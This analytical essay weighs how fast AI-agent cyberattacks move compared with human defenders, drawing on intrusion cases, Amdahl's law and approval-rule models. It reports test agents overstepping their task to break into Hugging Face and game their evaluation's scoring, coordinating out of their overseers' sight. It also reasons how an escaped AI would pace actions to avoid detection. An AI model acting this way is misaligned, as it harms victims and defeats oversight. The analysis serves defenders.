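The difference between how quickly an AI attacker reacts and how quickly it makes progress is clearest in a series of intrusions at Argentine healthcare organisations. CrowdStrike could follow them closely because the attacker had left the agents' files in a directory open to anyone on the internet. A supervisor agent chose each task and an executor agent carried it out. At one organisation, the network's defences blocked the first attempt. According to Columbus, the agent took 29 seconds to change tactics and go through a database to attack the domain controller, the machine that checks passwords for the whole network. It then took seventeen minutes to extract five password hashes, which are scrambled versions of passwords.

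The change of tactics therefore took less than 3% of the time. At 1,500 commands an hour, an agent could issue about 425 commands in those seventeen minutes. CrowdStrike's figures don't include a time for a person attempting the same thing. If a skilled human attacker would have needed five minutes to think of another approach and an hour to get the hashes, the agent changed tactics ten times as fast and got the hashes three and a half times as fast.

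Breakout time is how long an intruder takes to move from the first computer it enters to another on the same network. CrowdStrike introduced the measure in 2018, when the average was 1 hour and 58 minutes. The average for criminal intrusions had fallen to 48 minutes in its 2025 report, and CrowdStrike (2026) put it at 29 minutes for 2025, with a record of 27 seconds. These averages leave out intruders whom defenders stopped on the first computer.

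The fall from 118 minutes to 29 is about fourfold, but it compares two periods rather than AI with people, and most of it came before agents were running intrusions. George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, had called the 27-second record machine speed. At the company's conference in September 2026 he took that back and said it was "human speed with better tools". If he is right, the record is part of the human baseline, which for this stage is much faster than people who make the tempo argument usually assume.

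Other cases support him. CrowdStrike describes a criminal group, Snarky Spider, that deceives employees by phone. In one incident, it went from taking over an account to stealing data in less than five minutes. That is faster than a November 2025 case in which an attacker gained administrator powers in under ten minutes. Sysdig, a cloud security company, found signs that this attacker had used language models throughout. The attacker started with passwords that the victim had left in public storage, so the time excludes obtaining credentials, which can take weeks.

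CrowdStrike now wants to stop using breakout time as a metric. Its president, Michael Sentonas, told the conference that there was "no gap left to measure", but he was describing the fastest agents. The average breakout time is still 29 minutes, though that leaves a company little time to respond if its security staff have gone home.

### Whole campaigns

Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated the best-documented fast campaign, a ransomware attack. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes how a human attacker used several AI agents to take over much of a company's network in under ten hours. The agents got in through a public interface, mapped the internal systems and searched the company's code for passwords. They used the passwords they found to get into the system that stored the company's other secrets, including the master administrator's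 credentials. The agents then took over the software that builds and releases the company's programs, stole keys to its cloud accounts, and ran further work on the company's own AI service. They also wrote an 80-page report on the company's security failings.

Unit 42 estimates that human operators would normally need about two weeks to have the same effect. The ten-hour AI-assisted attack was eight times as fast if two weeks means ten eight-hour working days, and about 34 times as fast if it means 336 hours on the calendar. Calendar time is the better measure for a defender, who can also respond at night and on weekends. But the estimate is for the combined work of several red teams (specialists whom companies hire to attack them as a test). A criminal gang in a hurry may be less thorough and much quicker. In February, Unit 42 reported that in the fastest cases it had investigated, attackers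 went from first access to stealing data in 72 minutes, which was four times as fast as the year before and much faster than the ten-hour campaign.

The human attacker set the objectives and made the important decisions. Nobody has published how much of the ten hours the agents spent waiting for him. An escaped AI system would not have that delay, so it might finish sooner. It would still meet obstacles that speed does not overcome. For example, the agents failed to plant hidden access in the company's infrastructure code because the company had protected that code against unapproved changes, and acting quickly did not help them get around the protection.

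Other campaigns last much longer. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) describes how Vapor Panda, a group CrowdStrike links to China, used the DeepSeek language model and a set of AI agents called ARTEX against more than 200 organisations. One of the group's control servers attacked targets in at least 14 countries over 11 days, and the group got deep into the foreign ministries of two Latin American states. According to Elastic Security Labs, the intrusion in which 56 requests took 141 milliseconds lasted 16 days and covered four accounts. Those requests took up about one ten-millionth of that time. Neither case comes with an estimate of how long people would have taken, so we can't calculate how much faster the AI was.

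| Work | Attacker's figure | Baseline | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing one tool (Faisal) | 0.35 seconds | 50 seconds, assuming 200 words to read | about 140 |
| Commands in an hour (Columbus) | 1,500 | 36, one reading of "dozens" | about 42 |
| Moving to a second computer (CrowdStrike) | 29 minutes, average for criminals in 2025 | 118 minutes, average in the 2018 report | about 4 |
| Taking over a network (Unit 42) | under 10 hours | 80 working hours, or 336 on the calendar | more than 8, or more than 33 |

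The ratio falls as the work gets longer, though not smoothly. The figure for moving to a second computer is low partly because the 29-minute average includes many human attackers.

### Weak baselines and interested witnesses

The last column of the table is much less reliable than the second, because attackers' actions leave records with precise times, while the human baselines are assumptions, estimates by the companies concerned, or averages from another year. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) reviewed the research in July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack and its many thousands of automated actions. It found no comparable baseline for human-paced work and no common measure of tempo for attack and defence. It concluded that the published accounts show a need for faster defensive work but do not establish a measured advantage for either side.

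A fair test would not be hard to design. Researchers could give skilled people and AI agents identical copies of a realistic network, with the same starting access and goal, and time each stage of the attack. They could then repeat the test with a working security team defending the network.

The companies that publish these figures also sell protection against the attacks. CrowdStrike and Amazon announced theirs at customer conferences, Unit 42's report ends by recommending a Palo Alto Networks product, and the outlet that interviewed Meyers discloses that its video studio was a paid media partner of CrowdStrike's event. This affects which cases the companies publicise, though it is no reason to think that they invented the times. They have more reason to announce an intrusion that took twelve minutes than a failed attempt in which an agent tried to guess a password for three days.

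The sample in CrowdStrike's October report may also be biased toward faster attackers. CrowdStrike could watch the agents because all four attackers had left their files exposed. Attackers who make that mistake may be careless in other ways, and more willing to let agents run at full speed. More careful attackers, who could be slower, would be missing from the sample.

This casts little doubt on the ratios for reactions and commands, which are so large that the AI would still be much faster if the baseline were wrong by a factor of three. The same error could reduce the campaign ratio from eight to less than three.

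### Amdahl's law

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl explained in 1967 why a large speedup in one part of a job produces a smaller one overall. Suppose a job takes one unit of time, and a new tool makes a fraction f of it s times as fast. The part that the tool doesn't affect still takes 1 − f. The rest takes f/s. The overall speedup is therefore

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

If AI agents do 90% of an attack 100 times as fast as people, the attack takes 0.1 + 0.009 = 0.109 of the original time, so it runs about nine times as fast. Agents 1,000 times as fast as people would raise this only to 9.9 times, and no agent could raise it past ten, because the remaining tenth takes as long as before. Once the agents are 100 times as fast, that tenth already accounts for 92% of the attack's duration, so even faster agents would help the attacker very little.

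The formula can also be used to estimate how much of the time went on work the agents couldn't speed up, such as waiting for a program to build or for the human attacker to decide. If Unit 42's two weeks means 80 working hours, and the agents did everything else 42 times as fast as people, this work must have taken about eight of the ten hours. If two weeks means 336 hours, it took only about two. It is unclear from the published figures which estimate is closer.

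How much faster an AI-assisted attack is depends on which stages are counted. A criminal who demands a ransom has to wait for the victim to answer. If negotiations take a week with or without AI, the human version of Unit 42's case takes 21 days and the AI-assisted version about seven and a half. Including negotiations therefore reduces the speedup from 34 times to less than three.

Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, applies the same reasoning to cyberattacks, without the formula, in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025). Many stages of an attack depend on earlier ones, and some recur, as when an intruder has to survey the network again after each advance. Lohn argues that a whole campaign remains slow if any part of it does, and that much of the work was already fast before AI. He still thinks a shorter timeline would help attackers, because an attacker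 who needs weeks instead of months gives less warning, even if AI speeds up the defence more than the attack.

### What the attacker waits for

The slow steps in an attack are those whose timing the attacker doesn't control, and many of them depend on people. An employee has to open the email, answer the phone, or log in to a session that the intruder can then steal. A colleague has to approve a change to protected code. A buyer has to pay for stolen data, and a bank may hold a large transfer until a clerk reviews it.

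Networks and computers also impose delays. Copying ten terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 22 hours, however capable the attacker is. If a login system locks an account for half an hour after five wrong guesses, an attacker can make at most 240 guesses a day on that account. Some programs run only at night, and malware hidden in a software update does nothing until the victim installs it. Physical processes are slower still. An attacker that wants to damage a furnace must wait for it to overheat, and one that wants more computing power than it can steal must wait for somebody to build and connect the machines.

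The resources needed to run the agents can also limit them. Language models process text in small units called tokens, and each one uses some of the operator's money or computing time. CrowdStrike studied two groups that used simple software and concluded that the main barrier to a larger AI-run campaign was the token budget rather than the engineering, as Geller (2026) reports in *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*. An escaped system on stolen servers would not have to pay for tokens, but the number of servers would still limit it.

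An attacker can shorten some of these waits without thinking any faster, for example by waiting for many things at once. If each of 100 employees takes two days on average to open a malicious email, is equally likely to open it at any moment, and acts independently of the others, the average wait for the first is 29 minutes. This works only if any of the 100 will do. Lohn makes the same point about targets: an attacker who merely wants havoc in a region can go after the police station, the dam and the electricity grid together, and will probably get into one of them on time. An attacker who needs one specific dam gains much less. More attempts also give defenders more chances to notice the attack.

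Attackers can also act faster by reorganising their work. Some criminals specialise in breaking into networks and pass the access to a second group. The security company Mandiant, whose figures Columbus cites, found that the median time for this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. That is a speedup of more than 1,300 times, far larger than any in the table. Mandiant attributes it partly to the first group installing the second group's tools before handing over.

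The slow fraction in Amdahl's formula can change, because a persistent attacker will look for ways around the slowest step, then around the next slowest. The law limits the speedup for a particular plan, and another plan may have a higher limit. But an attacker that avoids every step involving other people gives up many options, including most fraud and nearly all extortion.

### Why some attackers go slowly

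An AI attacker's speed can make it easier to detect. Unit 42 advises defenders to look for bursts of requests, many simultaneous logins, and rapid alternation between refused and accepted requests. These are signs of an agent working at full speed, and few employees produce them by accident.

On the other hand, staying longer in a network gives its owners more time to stumble on the intruder. A calculation with invented numbers shows how the two risks trade off. Suppose an attack needs 1,000 actions, and the attacker carries out r of them an hour. Each hour on the network brings a 0.1% risk of discovery however quiet the attacker is. Activity adds a further hourly risk of r²/10,000,000. The square reflects alarms that respond to bursts, so that doubling the rate more than doubles the risk. Over the 1,000/r hours of the attack, the expected number of discoveries is

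1/r + r/10,000.

At 1,500 actions an hour, the attack takes 40 minutes and the chance of discovery is about 14%. At 100 an hour, it takes ten hours and the chance is about 2%. At ten an hour, it takes more than four days and the chance rises to nearly 10%. The safest rate for the attacker is 100 an hour, which is less than three times the 36 commands an hour assumed for a person.

The result depends on how the attacker's speed affects its chance of setting off an alarm. If each action were equally likely to set one off at any speed, the fastest rate would be the safest. The result also depends on how much the attacker would lose if discovered. A criminal with hundreds of possible victims can accept a 14% risk of discovery at each. An escaped AI system might lose everything the first time someone noticed it, so it has more reason to slow down, at least until it has enough copies in enough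 places to survive being noticed.

Lohn says attackers also delay some stages to avoid wasting their best methods, because defenders can observe and adapt to each new technique once it is used. He also suggests that the length of campaigns helps explain why states break into foreign power grids and similar systems in peacetime and then wait. He mentions a view that Russia's cyberattacks during its 2022 invasion of Ukraine achieved less than they might have because the attackers had too little time to prepare.

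Preparation of this kind partly answers the objection to the tempo argument based on Amdahl's law. If an AI system does the slow work in secret over months, the defenders see only the fast part of the conflict. By then, employees have already opened their emails and the hidden access is in place. The speed ratio on the day could therefore be close to the ratio for commands rather than the much lower one for whole campaigns. But the attacker has to stay undetected during those months, when its speed is of little use.

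## Whether many AI agents act as one attacker

An escaped AI system would probably run as many copies, and the tempo argument assumes that they act as one attacker, without bargaining among themselves. Any time the copies spend consulting, waiting for each other or fixing each other's mistakes weakens that assumption.

Copies of one model have advantages over a human organisation. They start with the same knowledge and habits, so their messages to each other can omit most of the explanation a person would need. One copy can give another its complete notes in minutes. The copies also have no careers or departmental budgets to protect.

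Each copy of an AI agent works from its own context, the text it can take into account at one time, and learns what another copy has found only by reading about it. A group of 1,200 agents has 719,400 possible pairs. A shared message board saves them from contacting each other one by one, but if each agent posts five messages an hour, every agent has about 6,000 new messages an hour to read or skip. Agents that skip messages will sometimes repeat work that others have done. Copies also tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

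### 1,200 agents on a message board

The attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and datasets, is the best evidence of how a large group of agents behaves. In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Each agent was supposed to work alone. Researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents got in touch through an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the attackers were copies of one unreleased research model, and nearly all the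 rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Three hours after the first message, more than 50 agents had joined the group and posted 1,188 messages. Newcomers usually understood even very terse messages at once. METR suggests this may be because the agents were the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder gave it a file of notes, and the new agent began assigning work to others, though nobody had appointed it. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that led back to this coordinator. But it sent only about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Its share fell from about 20% on July 9 to 5% two days later as other coordinators, also unappointed, took over.

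At about 9:40 on July 10 (all times are UTC), one agent found working login credentials for Hugging Face. At about 4:40 the next day, the same agent found a way to read files on the company's servers. By 6:00 the share of agents taking part in the attack was climbing steeply from about 20%, and hundreds more switched to it around noon. At about 16:00 another agent ran its own programs on Hugging Face's servers. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in this period quickly joined in.

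The group therefore needed between 80 minutes and seven hours to change direction after the most important discovery. Even 80 minutes is about 165 times as long as the 29 seconds a single agent took to change tactics in the Argentine hospital intrusions. The two changes differ in size, but a truly unified attacker would not have needed to persuade anyone.

At most 53 of the 533 agents did not quickly join. An agent might have stayed out because it refused, was busy or was running out of budget. The 90% figure also excludes agents that never used the board, which were the great majority of those OpenAI had started. The agents that joined the attack often recognised that it was outside their task, but reasoned that it would help their peers.

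### Three hundred actions an hour

Investigators recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. Hugging Face's replay of the log covers 108 hours, from 2:28 on July 9, before the agents had reached the company's own systems, to 14:14 on July 13. Over that period, the whole group averaged 163 actions an hour. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) says that the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside the company's infrastructure. The average would have been 293 an hour if all the recovered actions had fallen within that time. The busiest day was July 11, with 7,677 actions, or 320 an hour, by the count in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

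CrowdStrike's figure for a single fast agent is 1,500 commands an hour. On its busiest day, a group of about 700 agents produced roughly a fifth as many recorded actions as one agent would at that rate, and each member averaged fewer than one every two hours. This comparison understates the group's activity, because Hugging Face recovered its count from logs on one outside machine and the agents were also working elsewhere. The agents also spent much of their effort communicating. Messages and files outnumbered recorded attack actions by about four to one, although many of the messages concerned other projects.

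Most of the actions also failed, according to Hugging Face's account as reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). These failures may not have slowed the group much, because when hundreds of agents search at once, only one has to succeed and tell the others. The two discoveries on July 11 spread this way.

### What coordination cost

The main coordinator noted in its reasoning that there were "too many duplicate efforts". The history of the board's mailboxes shows how duplication arises. On the evening of July 9, less than a day after the first message, the board's main list had grown to 14 megabytes. At four characters per token, that is about 3.5 million tokens, far more than an agent can sensibly read before each decision. One agent set up a personal mailbox to get around this problem, but no one ever wrote to it. Five hours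 later another agent, apparently unaware of the first, invented the same thing. Other agents began copying the idea about eight hours after that. So a simple, useful convention took about 13 hours to spread among agents that could post a message in seconds.

The agents also developed rules for shared work. An agent could "own" a file, call a hold on changes to it, or veto a plan. In one case, a shared file disappeared while its owner was not responding. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to restore it because only the owner was allowed to write to the file. The teammate announced a countdown to allow time for a veto, which delayed the repair. When no veto came, it restored the file, and the owner later thanked it.

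Another agent proposed a riskier step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Nobody did, and the agent went ahead. A veto protects a group only if the members have time to read the proposal, and giving them that time slows everyone down. Agents that skip the wait run into conflicts. One found that somebody had overwritten its work despite a hold, so a job it had planned was about to run the wrong program.

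On the morning of July 13, an agent mistakenly posted under another agent's name and triggered an unintended action. Within about an hour, agents were cryptographically signing important messages, and at least 19 were doing so by the end of the day. Few human organisations could introduce a new security procedure that fast. However, one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

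The error that wasted the most effort was one the agents shared. METR found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, although OpenAI (2026) at first described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers, but they believed that the scoring would reject any answer obtained in an unintended way. OpenAI was running no such check, so they could have submitted their answers and received full marks. The belief was hard to test because an agent stopped running once it had submitted, and hundreds of copies spent days on the nonexistent obstacle. In Boyd's terms, the agents had a faulty orientation, and passing messages faster only helped them share it.

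### Two days to contain the attack, nine to identify the attacker

Hugging Face did not say what time it noticed the intruders. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday, July 16, says the company detected and responded to the attack "earlier this week". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it. The attack ended on Monday, July 13, so the company would have detected it around Saturday, July 11. Both accounts could be right if an automatic alert came on the weekend and the main response began on Monday. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

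Two days was too slow to stop the agents from gaining control. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), they went from running their first program to having administrator powers over several groups of servers in under 13 hours. Counting from 16:00 on July 11, they had those powers by about 5:00 on July 12, about 33 hours before the last recorded action. The harm was still limited. Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, and found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

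Language models that sort Hugging Face's security alerts flagged the intrusion, and AI agents then went through more than 17,000 logged events to reconstruct what had happened. The company estimates that the reconstruction took hours instead of the usual days. It lost some time at the start because commercial models refused much of the work, as their safeguards could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own machines. If the reconstruction took six hours instead of three days, it was twelve times as fast, but this did not shorten the time before the response began.

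OpenAI took much longer to understand its own part in the attack. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a worried customer, to ask whether the intruder had affected its data. An internal alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate its own systems. The next day, according to Willison, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found while investigating, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attackers had used them. OpenAI then realised that the two cases were the same incident, nine days after its agents had broken in and a week after the attack had ended. It told the public on July 21.

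For most of those nine days, OpenAI did not know that it had anything to decide, so slow deliberation does not explain them. It later acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. A similar problem had also arisen shortly before, on July 4, when agents using an earlier message board overloaded an internal system and caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, erased the board and restarted its tests on July 7. Some of the new agents were in contact again about 20 hours after the first of them began work.

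### One agent against a team

Nobody ran the Hugging Face attack with fewer agents, so we can't tell from it whether 700 agents did better than seven would have. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) compared single agents with teams, on a much smaller scale and with harmless tasks. It tested 180 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising the work. Team members worked independently, reported to a coordinator, talked among themselves or did a mixture of these. The single agents and the teams had the same tools and similar token budgets.

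Teams with a coordinator scored about 81% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. But every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent on a planning task in which each step depended on the last. Errors multiplied about 17-fold among independent agents and about fourfold under a coordinator.

These results measure the quality of the work rather than its speed, and they come from models that are at least a year old. The fixed budget also puts teams at a disadvantage, because every token used for a message leaves one fewer for the task. An escaped system that ran each new copy on another stolen server would not face that trade-off in the same form. Larger projects have been demonstrations without a comparison. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that a swarm of agents had built a buggy, incomplete web browser for the coding company Cursor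 at considerable cost.

Agents can divide some of the work in an attack, such as searching for a forgotten password, but other steps have to happen in order. The attacker must find the password before using it to control one machine, and must control that machine before using it to reach the next. Suppose searching takes up 80% of the time a lone agent would need, and 700 copies think of only 20 different places to look. The search then runs 20 times as fast, and by Amdahl's formula the whole attack runs 1/(0.2 + 0.8/20), or about 4.2, times as fast. Another 700 copies with the same 20 ideas would not speed it up further.

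### How close the group came to being one attacker

The agents in the July attack shared an aim more than a plan. Some agents that had little budget left, or believed they had already spoiled their own chances of passing, ran experiments that might ruin their own task so that the others could learn from the results. Human organisations find it hard to get such sacrifices from their members. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long time.

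But the members also had separate interests. Coordinators sent recruiters to press others into the risky experiments. One agent proposed an experiment that would help the group, then cancelled its own version minutes before finishing because it judged the risk to its score too high. A few agents traded favours by agreeing to keep processes running for each other. By the strict definition, a group whose members bargain is not a unified attacker. This group had eager members and excellent internal communication, but no one in overall charge. Such a group is still likely to be far quicker than a coalition of governments, so premise 2 can still hold in a weaker form, but the speed of one agent is a poor guide to the speed of the whole group.

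The group was also not robust. At about 1:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack. Activity then fell sharply. METR doesn't know what stopped them. The attack had also failed to find anything useful about the scoring, so the loss of the coordinators may explain only part of the decline.

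METR's findings rest on incomplete evidence. OpenAI set the period under study, which ended on July 13, and withheld some figures as trade secrets. The investigators could not run the main model themselves and had to reconstruct the times of individual actions. Most of the about 1,300 transcripts were too long for a person to read, so copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part, did most of the reading. METR warns that these copies may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the attackers were.

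The investigation did not cover the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems, which went on until July 19. A later wave of agents found the board after July 13 and adopted the signing scheme, so the group may have become better organised over time. It is also unclear how the agents would have behaved against an opponent they were trying to beat. When Hugging Face shut them out, one agent told the others that a credential no longer worked, and another guessed that the server was overloaded and decided to wait.

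## Why committees take hours or days to respond

The third premise of the tempo argument is that committees cannot close the speed gap, even with powerful AI tools. To respond to an attack, human defenders have to detect the intruder, assemble the people responsible, agree on what is happening, authorise a response and carry it out. AI tools greatly shorten some of these steps but hardly shorten others, so the premise depends on which steps take the most time.

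### The attack on a Dutch institute

The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD) is a volunteer organisation that looks for security flaws in other people's systems and warns the owners. On the evening of September 21, 2026, an attacker got into its helpdesk software through two previously unreported flaws. According to WATTBA's *AI-agent kaapte binnen 1,3 seconde een beheerderssessie bij DIVD* (2026), an AI agent took over an administrator's session within 1.3 seconds of the administrator logging in and soon had full control of the server.

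Columbus reports DIVD's published response times: 19 minutes to detect the attack, 19 hours to mount a first response and another nine hours to contain the intruder. Detection took about 1% of the total time. WATTBA puts the alarm at 15 minutes, which barely changes that share. Muncaster (2026), in *Two Zero-Days Exploited in Attack on Dutch Institute for Vulnerability*, says DIVD noticed the activity only on September 24, but that is the day DIVD CSIRT, the institute's response team, first posted about the attack.

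The attacker was inside for about 26 hours. The agent ran on ARTEX, the tool that Vapor Panda had used, and wrote 990 small programs, or one every minute and a half. DIVD thinks a person would have written a few dozen at most. The attacker gained administrator rights in the programs that volunteers use to plan and document their work, and copied the titles of about 41,000 helpdesk tickets and almost 49,000 email addresses. DIVD says the attacker stole no information about unpublished flaws but had partial access to old emails about flaws and to lists of vulnerable systems.

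DIVD said that segmentation, which means dividing a network into sealed-off sections, helped limit the damage. The segmentation was in place during the 19 hours before anyone responded.

The published times don't show how much of those 19 hours went to gathering people, understanding the attack or approving a plan. The alarm came in the evening, so the delay included a night and the first response came the following afternoon or early evening. According to Columbus, the team also had to assemble in person as part of the containment effort. Volunteers may also have jobs in the morning.

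WATTBA concludes that the weak point was the time between alarm and action. This is correct but incomplete, because people may have debated for hours or nobody may have looked at the alarm until morning. A faster way of approving decisions would help only in the first case.

Amdahl's law applies to defenders as well as attackers. Instant detection would have saved DIVD 19 minutes out of 28 hours. If better tools had cut the last nine hours to one, the response would still have taken more than 20 hours. Cutting the 19-hour wait to one hour would have reduced the total to a little over ten hours.

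### Where AI tools save time

AI tools help most with detection and sorting alarms. Cisco reports that at its European conference in 2026 an AI agent examined 179 possible incidents, dismissed 176 as false alarms and passed three to people. It estimates that the same work would have taken an analyst most of a week. Cisco sells the product, and both the figures and the judgement that all 176 dismissals were correct are its own.

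Sorting alarms well may also help assemble people faster. If 98% of alarms are false and staff have to get up for every one, they will soon stop hurrying. Staff who are called only for the three serious cases have much more reason to come quickly. But this works only if the organisation trusts the tool, because most of the time saved is lost if a manager wants the other 176 alarms checked by hand.

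Working out what happened is also getting faster. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack on its systems in hours. SANS, a security training organisation, says more modestly that a well-prepared team can turn tens of thousands of traces into one timeline "in days, not weeks". But agreeing on a response can take longer than building the timeline. A sales director may accept the whole timeline and still oppose closing the company's online shop.

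Defenders can avoid part of this delay by acting before they fully understand the attack. Tim Burke, who runs a consulting firm, told Muncaster that the first hour should go to isolating machines, restricting accounts and blocking suspicious connections while the team determines what happened. This makes sense when the action is easy to reverse, but less so when isolating the wrong machine would cut a hospital off from its patients' records.

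Waiting for authorisation can delay a response even after software has found the problem and chosen a remedy. Darktrace's *To be XOR not to be* describes a customer's infected device that made hundreds of thousands of connections to its attackers' servers before the customer removed it. Darktrace's product could have blocked the device's outgoing connections for an hour, but the customer had set it to wait for human confirmation. Darktrace, which sells automatic blocking, says it would have "entirely prevented" the attack, though an attacker who lost one device might have tried another.

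Disabling one account is a quick decision to carry out, but making sure that the intruder has gone takes longer. An agent that has written 990 programs may have left several ways back in. DIVD shut down and rebuilt everything in its data centre. AI tools can speed up the search for hidden access and much of the rebuilding, but somebody has to decide when the systems are safe enough to reconnect.

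### Five approvers and four rules

How long authorisation takes depends heavily on the rule for approving a decision. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose five people may have to approve an order to disconnect a network. Each answers independently, after a random time that averages two hours. The times follow an exponential distribution, so most answers come fairly quickly and a few take much longer.

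If the five answer one after another, the average wait is 5 × 2 = 10 hours. If the organisation asks them all at once and needs every answer, it waits for the slowest person. The first of the five answers comes after 2/5 of an hour on average, the second 2/4 of an hour after that, the third after another 2/3, and so on. The average wait for all five is

2 × (1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 4.6 hours.

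If the order needs approval from any three of the five, only the first three terms count, and the average wait is about 1.6 hours. If any one of them can approve it, the average wait is 0.4 hours, or 24 minutes.

The table's last column applies these waits to the earlier example, in which an attacker moved every ten minutes and each move had a 5% chance of making the reply useless.

| Rule | Average wait | Chance that the order is still useful |
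|---|---|---|
| All five, one after another | 10 hours | about 9% |
| All five, asked at once | 4.6 hours | about 30% |
| Any three of five | 1.6 hours | about 64% |
| Any one of five | 0.4 hours | about 89% |

The first figure is higher than the 5% for a fixed wait of ten hours because random waits are sometimes short.

An organisation that moves from the first rule to the third cuts its wait by more than 80% without buying new tools or needing anyone to think faster. To save as much time with AI tools alone, it would have to cut each person's average response time from two hours to about 19 minutes. Premise 3 is therefore too strong if it means that committees cannot become much faster. But even under the quickest rule, the defenders wait 24 minutes, during which an agent issuing 1,500 commands an hour would issue 600.

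The illustration leaves out disagreement, which can easily double the wait. If the five answer in turn, and each has a one-in-five chance of sending the order back to the start with a question, the average number of answers needed rises from five to about ten. The average wait rises from 10 hours to more than 20.

The calculation also leaves out sleep. If the alarm comes at 11 p.m. and all five people are asleep until 7 a.m., approval takes eight hours longer under every rule. Approval by any one person takes 8.4 hours instead of 0.4, and approval by all five in turn takes 18 hours instead of 10. The slowest rule then takes about twice as long as the fastest, rather than 25 times as long. At night an organisation gains more from having one approver awake than from adopting a faster rule. A legal review that must finish before anyone can vote also delays every rule equally, though AI tools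 could shorten the drafting and research.

Some attacks are too fast for any of the four rules, and this was true before AI agents existed. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) points out that language models are among the slowest forms of automation. WannaCry, a program that spread by itself from computer to computer in 2017, could have infected hundreds of systems in the time a chatbot takes to answer "hello". A committee could not have stopped such a program at the first machine, but it could still make decisions about the machines the program had not reached.

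### Defenders with professional staff

Professional defenders may respond much faster than DIVD's volunteers and still be slower than an intruder. CrowdStrike used to set its own professionals a target called 1-10-60: detect an intrusion in one minute, investigate it in ten and remedy it in 60. DIVD would have responded about 28 times as fast if it had met that target. But the average criminal intruder in 2025 took 29 minutes to reach a second computer, and a team that met the target could still be at work by then. Meyers told Columbus that the rule is now "kind of dead".

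Hugging Face, which employs engineers and uses AI tools to sort alerts, took about two days to end the attack on it. Taiwan's government took longer to warn others about an intrusion into its systems, which Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* dates to July 1–4, 2026. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* reports that the system behind the intrusion seems to have planned and adapted the campaign with little human steering. Taiwan's digital ministry said that its monitoring units noticed the activity in July and that it began issuing advisories on July 20, 16 days after the intrusion ended by Tenable's dates.

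The ministry did not say when it noticed the activity, so the 16 days may include slow detection as well as slow agreement. An advisory also warns other organisations, and the agencies under attack may have acted before it was issued. The case is good evidence that official warnings can come too late for a four-day attack, but weaker evidence of how long a ministry needs to disconnect a server.

Large institutions can also move much faster. At about 5 p.m. Dutch time on October 20, the reference numbers of two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, began to circulate before the agreed announcement. The fix was due at 4 p.m. the next day. *Websites uit voorzorg offline door lek in PHP* (Lahousse, 2026) reports that many Dutch and Belgian organisations took their sites offline without waiting for it. They included DigiD, the Dutch government's login service, the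 lower house of parliament, several hospitals and a medication system for nursing homes. The organisations had less than 23 hours, including a night, to decide.

Each of these organisations could take down its own site without permission from the others. They also had a public warning, a known remedy and a date for it, so they could estimate how long they would be offline. Defenders against an escaped AI system would have few of these advantages. They would need other companies and countries to act, and nobody could tell them when the problem would end.

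### When many victims need help at once

A committee may also have to wait for specialists. Few organisations employ people who can trace an intruder through thousands of machines, and most of the rest hire a firm when they need one. If many victims call in the same week, some will have to wait.

The number of possible attackers is growing fast. According to Columbus, CrowdStrike had by October recorded three times as many intrusions by AI agents in the second half of 2026 as in the whole of the first. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, about 90% of which first appeared after the tool was removed from the code-hosting site GitHub. Some of these users are presumably harmless, since ARTEX is meant for testing security and a control panel is not itself an attack.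 But Earth Grob, who runs Merlon, the security firm that investigated the DIVD attack with the institute, told WATTBA that any motivated amateur could now carry out a similar attack.

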